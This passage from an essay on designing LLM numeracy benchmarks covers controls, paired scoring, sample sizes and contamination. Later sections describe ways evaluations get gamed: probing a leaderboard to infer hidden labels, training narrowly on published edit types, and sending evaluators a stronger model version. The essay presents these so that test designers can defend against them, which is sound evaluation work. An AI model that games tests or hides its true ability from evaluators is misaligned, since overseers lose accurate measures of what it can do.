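The wrong figures should also vary in size, because a rough estimate might be enough to reject $23 million. Other sets could use larger amounts and smaller gaps, such as a claim of $1,863 million when the table gives $1,842 million. Panda suggests reporting the size of error at which a model catches half the wrong figures, which is more informative than an average over easy and hard errors.

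Incomplete tables can make a capable model appear error-prone. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 41 of Panda's 43 clean accounts, and in 39 of these cases it had found a real discrepancy with a harmless explanation. For example, it added up three of Cisco's current assets, got $18.2 billion and flagged the mismatch with the stated total of $35.0 billion. The simplified accounts had left out the other assets. The prompt should state that lines may be missing, and the claims should depend only on figures given to the model.

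### Controls

The evaluator should test every model on the original items again, in the same run and with the same settings as the edited ones. This prevents regression to the mean from looking like an effect of the edits. Repeating the originals also shows how often a model's result changes when the item and settings stay the same. If 8% of results change between two identical runs, a 10% rate of change after an edit is mostly noise.

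Another control is to remove the tables and make the model choose between True and False. Accuracy should be close to 50% on the items whose answer is True or False when the table is included. A clearly higher score would mean that the claims contain clues or that the answers are not properly balanced. If the companies are real, it could also mean that the model remembers their figures, which is one reason to use invented companies.

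It is also useful to compare language models with a simple program, because a model that does no better than the program adds little on that test. Panda's program, for example, checks 15 accounting rules and caught 52.8% of the errors without flagging any clean accounts.

People need to check some of the answer keys, even when a program calculated them. If they check 300 randomly chosen items and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the keys are wrong. They should work out each answer without seeing the key, because a plausible wrong key is easy to accept.

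A model that helped build a test shouldn't be evaluated on it. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to insert errors into 973 financial documents and to filter out unsuitable ones, before five experts reviewed the rest. GPT-4o then had the highest score of the 11 model configurations tested. It may have been the strongest, but the filter could also have favored errors that GPT-4o can recognize.

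### Scoring

He et al. also tested people, and the comparison illustrates why an evaluation should count false flags as well as errors caught. On errors that required reasoning, such as a report that claims 10.9% growth above a table that gives 5.7%, GPT-4o found 57.35% and people found 44.00%. But only 28.42% of GPT-4o's flags were correct, compared with 84.62% of people's.

A fair score therefore has to combine true and false items. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) describes a method for experiments in which people judge two versions of the same thing, such as a guitar recorded through a real amplifier and through a digital imitation. The method groups the pairs by the combination of answers given to the two versions. In a numeracy evaluation, a pair is one claim shown with a table that makes it true and with a table that makes it false.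 A model's results on 100 pairs might look like this.

| Answer when the claim is true | Answer when the claim is false | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | 60 |
| True | True | 25 |
| False | False | 10 |
| False | True | 5 |

The model gets 60% of the pairs right. It labels 85% of the true claims true, but also 30% of the false ones, so its sensitivity (d′) is 1.56 and its bias (c) is −0.26, a mild tendency to answer True. The evaluator should report the pair accuracy, sensitivity and bias.

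When the model can choose among three answers, "cannot be determined" counts as not calling a claim true. The evaluator should report separately how often the model gives that answer when the table has enough information to check the claim. Otherwise, a model could score well on tables with missing figures by answering "cannot be determined" most of the time.

Düvel and Kopiez advise against presenting paired items one after the other, since people could compare them from memory. For a language model, the simplest precaution is to ask each question in a new conversation.

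An evaluation should count refusals, failed calls and cut-off answers separately. Panda left a run of Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the main comparison because 40 of its 108 calls had failed. Dropping only the failed calls can bias a result if calls fail more often on some kinds of item. When Ishraq and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.5-4B detected contradictions, it ran out of tokens in 39.9% of attempts at the most familiar problems and 23.6% at the least familiar. The evaluator should report accuracy with unfinished answers counted as wrong, accuracy on finished answers, and the share of answers that were unfinished.

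### How many sets does the test need?

To test whether editing lowers a model's accuracy, the evaluator takes one original item and one edited item, chosen in advance, from each contrast set. Half of the originals should be true and half false, so that a model's bias towards one answer doesn't by itself lower its accuracy on the edited items.

Only the sets in which the model gets one item right and the other wrong provide evidence of a change. Statisticians call these discordant pairs, and McNemar's test compares how many go in each direction. Let p be the share of pairs that are discordant, and let d be the net drop, which is the share that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. The number of pairs needed is

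n = (1.96√p + 0.84√(p − d²))² / d².

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size d. Zarathu publishes the formula as code and credits it to a 1987 article by Connor. Stata's command for planning such tests, *power pairedproportions*, uses the same significance level and power by default.

For example, if 7.5% of the pairs go from right to wrong and 2.5% go from wrong to right, then p = 0.10 and d = 0.05, and the test needs about 312 pairs, while detecting a smaller drop takes far more.

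| Discordant pairs (p) | Net drop (d) | Pairs needed (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 155 |
| 10% | 5 points | 312 |
| 20% | 5 points | 625 |
| 10% | 2 points | 1,960 |

The choice of test makes a small difference. Düvel and Kopiez recommend an exact version of McNemar's test, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the usual exact version has considerably less power. In the cases that paper examined, a variant called mid-p needs at most about three more pairs than the standard test. According to SAS, Miettinen's sample-size formula tends to be slightly more accurate than Connor's but can recommend too few pairs.

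All these numbers assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same table aren't, just like variants of the same word problem. Düvel and Kopiez give a correction for people who each judge several pairs, and the same reasoning applies to tables. With n tables and k pairs per table, the effective number of pairs is

N = n × k / C,

where C lies between 1 (the pairs from a table are independent) and k (they all succeed or fail together). In the worst case, 312 pairs from 78 tables are worth only 78. A mixed-effects model can use all 12 items in every set without counting them as independent, but it can't make up for having too few tables.

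The same formula applies when two models answer the same items. Panda compared Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4.1 on 105 sets of accounts and found 41 that only Claude classified correctly and none that only GPT-4.1 did. A difference that large is obvious even in a small test. All 41 were clean accounts, so the difference came entirely from GPT-4.1's false alarms.

### Training on the edits

Once a test is public, a developer can generate thousands of similar items and train on them. If the model gets better at checking figures in general as a result, its higher score is deserved and the training doesn't count as gaming.

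Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested whether the benefits of training on such data carry over to new kinds of edit. They trained RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and most sets had one kind of edit that changed the correct label. They then tested the model on other kinds, including changed quantities, such as "two children" becoming "three children".

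| Training data | Accuracy on the same kind of edit | Accuracy on changed quantities |
|---|---|---|
| No edited examples | n/a | 74.4% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 69.9% |
| Inserted words | 79.3% | 66.3% |
| Replaced phrases | 75.3% | 71.3% |

Training on edits that didn't focus on quantities made the model worse at detecting changed quantities. Joshi and He attribute this to the model learning to use only the parts of a sentence that the training edits changed. For example, if training statements become false when "eating" is changed to "drinking", the model learns to use the verb and relies less on the number.

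They also worked this out for a simple linear model. Suppose the genuine clues to a label have a combined squared strength of 1, the misleading clues are equally strong, and the edits change only some of the genuine ones. Under their assumptions, training on the edits increases the model's error if the edited clues have a combined squared strength below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77. Training on edits that cover only half of the genuine clues' squared strength can therefore be worse than training without edits.

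Results on yes-or-no questions were better. Training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%, although edited examples made up only a small part of the training set. Using more kinds of edit with the same amount of data also improved accuracy on a different dataset. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a method that trains models to be less confident about heavily altered text. The effect often failed to carry over to new kinds of alteration unless the training included several kinds.

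These models are old, and neither study trained a model on changed numbers to test whether it also improved on other edits. Aarnes and Setty did this in their 2026 follow-up, and the training helped with wrong ranges but hardly at all with masked figures. Training seems to transfer only between edits that require the same comparison.

Training may also just change how readily a model rejects solutions. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) examines models that check each step of a mathematical solution. The best training method raised Qwen3-14B's success at locating errors in altered solutions from 14.35% to 81.67%. The paper concludes that such training shifts the threshold between accepting unusual solutions and rejecting suspicious ones, rather than improving mathematical ability uniformly. It therefore recommends balancing valid and invalid solutions.

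An evaluator can check for narrow training by leaving some kinds of edit out of the published examples. The published edits might include wrong amounts and missing cells, while the hidden ones move a figure to the wrong year or change the table's heading from millions to thousands. If a model does much better than its rivals on the published edits but no better on the hidden ones, its developer probably trained it on the published kinds. The same comparison can reveal a prompt written for known edits, such as the *NumPert* prompt that warned about altered numbers.

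### Working out hidden labels from a leaderboard

Keeping labels secret doesn't fully protect them if entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores. Ishraq and colleagues describe exploiting this in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, where entrants predict whether a model's correct solution is robust or spurious. One leaderboard had 14 hidden cases from four models, and another had 21.

On the smaller leaderboard, submitting "spurious" for every case scored 7 out of 14. Changing the answer to "robust" for one model at a time raised the score to 8 for Qwen and for DeepSeek, and lowered it to 6 for Skywork and for Olmo. If a model has r robust and q spurious cases, this change alters the score by r − q, so Qwen had one more robust case than spurious.

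With n cases for a model and a change in score of d, the robust share is

(n + d) / 2n.

Other submissions implied that Qwen had five cases, so its robust share was (5 + 1)/10, or 60%. The share was two thirds for DeepSeek and one third for each of the other two models. An entrant could score 9 out of 14 without reading any problems by giving each model its more common label.

Knowing the shares also improved a real method. Early in the competition, an entry received all of a model's problems at once and could rank them. Ranking them by how familiar they were to the model scored 10, and using the inferred shares to decide how many to call robust raised the score to 12. When the organizers switched to sending one problem at a time, the method could no longer rank them, and its score fell to 9. From 17 recorded scores, Ishraq and colleagues could narrow the hidden labels to two patterns.

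They reported all this openly, including a case where tuning to the leaderboard may have misled them. They labeled every case from gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort "spurious" because that scored better on the larger leaderboard. In the organizers' public data, that label would be correct for only 2 of 7 such cases. Tuning to a small hidden test set can raise a method's leaderboard score while making it worse on new problems.

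In the design with three tables, every set has four items with each label, so knowing the label balance doesn't help anyone game the test. Scoring whole pairs helps further, because a constant answer never gets both members of a pair right. Every constant submission would therefore score zero and reveal nothing about the labels.

An entrant who changes the answer to one pair at a time could still learn from exact scores whether each change helped. Rounding published scores to the nearest whole percentage point would hide most such changes in a test of 312 sets, where one set is worth about 0.3 points. The organizers can also limit the number of submissions and base the final ranking on items not used to score earlier submissions. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge plans a private final test with 30 to 50 new problems.

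### New numbers for every run

A program can draw new revenues and costs and recalculate the labels each time someone runs the test, so that memorized answers are useless. All the models in a comparison should get the same draw, because otherwise one may get easier numbers and the paired test no longer applies. The program should also keep the new numbers within the size limits and reject draws that break the rounding rule.

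Luong and colleagues built IMO-AnswerBench by making one-time changes to past competition problems. Experts or language models reworded the problems, renamed objects, changed numbers, restated the mathematics or added irrelevant details. In one problem, they replaced a general n with 25 and added a function irrelevant to the question.

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|
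| Grok 4 | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 63.9% | 61.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.8% | 23.0% |

The drops are small, between 1.8 and 3.5 points. The paper's text mentions a gap of up to 11.2% for o4-mini, but its published results include no gap that large for any model, even within a single subject. The models probably gained little from memorizing these answers, or the alterations weren't enough to remove the advantage. Many problems changed in several ways at once, so the scores don't show how much of each drop comes from memorization and how much from a change in difficulty.

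The altered problems are now public too, and Luong and colleagues expect them to end up in training data. A fixed set of edits therefore protects a test only for a while, but a program that draws new numbers can keep producing unseen items. New numbers don't hide the template, though, so a developer can still train on the method.

A benchmark can also influence a model that never trains on it. Luong and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, say that IMO-AnswerBench played a crucial role in developing Gemini Deep Think. That model then scored 80.0% on the benchmark, compared with 73.1% for the best model from another company. A developer who uses a test to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep those that suit the test, though the lead may well be real. A comparison run by an outside group on its own hidden items would be more neutral.

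### Costs and remaining weaknesses

Running the models is fairly cheap. Panda paid about $1 to $5 per model for 108 questions. At that rate, a test with 312 sets of 12 items, or 3,744 questions, would cost about $35 to $173 per model. The repeated originals and the run without tables would add to this, and models that reason at length could cost much more.

Human labor accounts for most of the expense. The test needs 312 different tables, and for each one people have to write suitable claims, set the rounding limits and check the answer key. If each table takes half an hour, this work takes 156 hours before anyone writes the hidden edits. The evaluator has to replace those edits regularly, since every use gives developers another chance to learn about them.

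When a benchmark's questions and answer key are secret, outside researchers cannot correct errors in them. They found many of the faulty items in GSM8K and SVAMP because anyone could read those datasets. Publishing old items when new ones replace them would allow such checks, though only after the scores have appeared.

Testing a commercial model can also expose hidden items, because the evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's computers. A contract can forbid keeping the items, but the evaluator may be unable to verify that the developer complies. The developer could also submit a version of the model with more reasoning time than customers get. The evaluator can make this harder by buying access through an ordinary account, provided the developer doesn't recognize the account.

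No design can stop a developer from generating unlimited practice tables from the published description. A model trained on them might learn to check gross profit reliably, in any table and with any numbers, and still miss a wrong tax rate or a loss reported as a gain. The evaluator would discover this only if the hidden edits included those errors.
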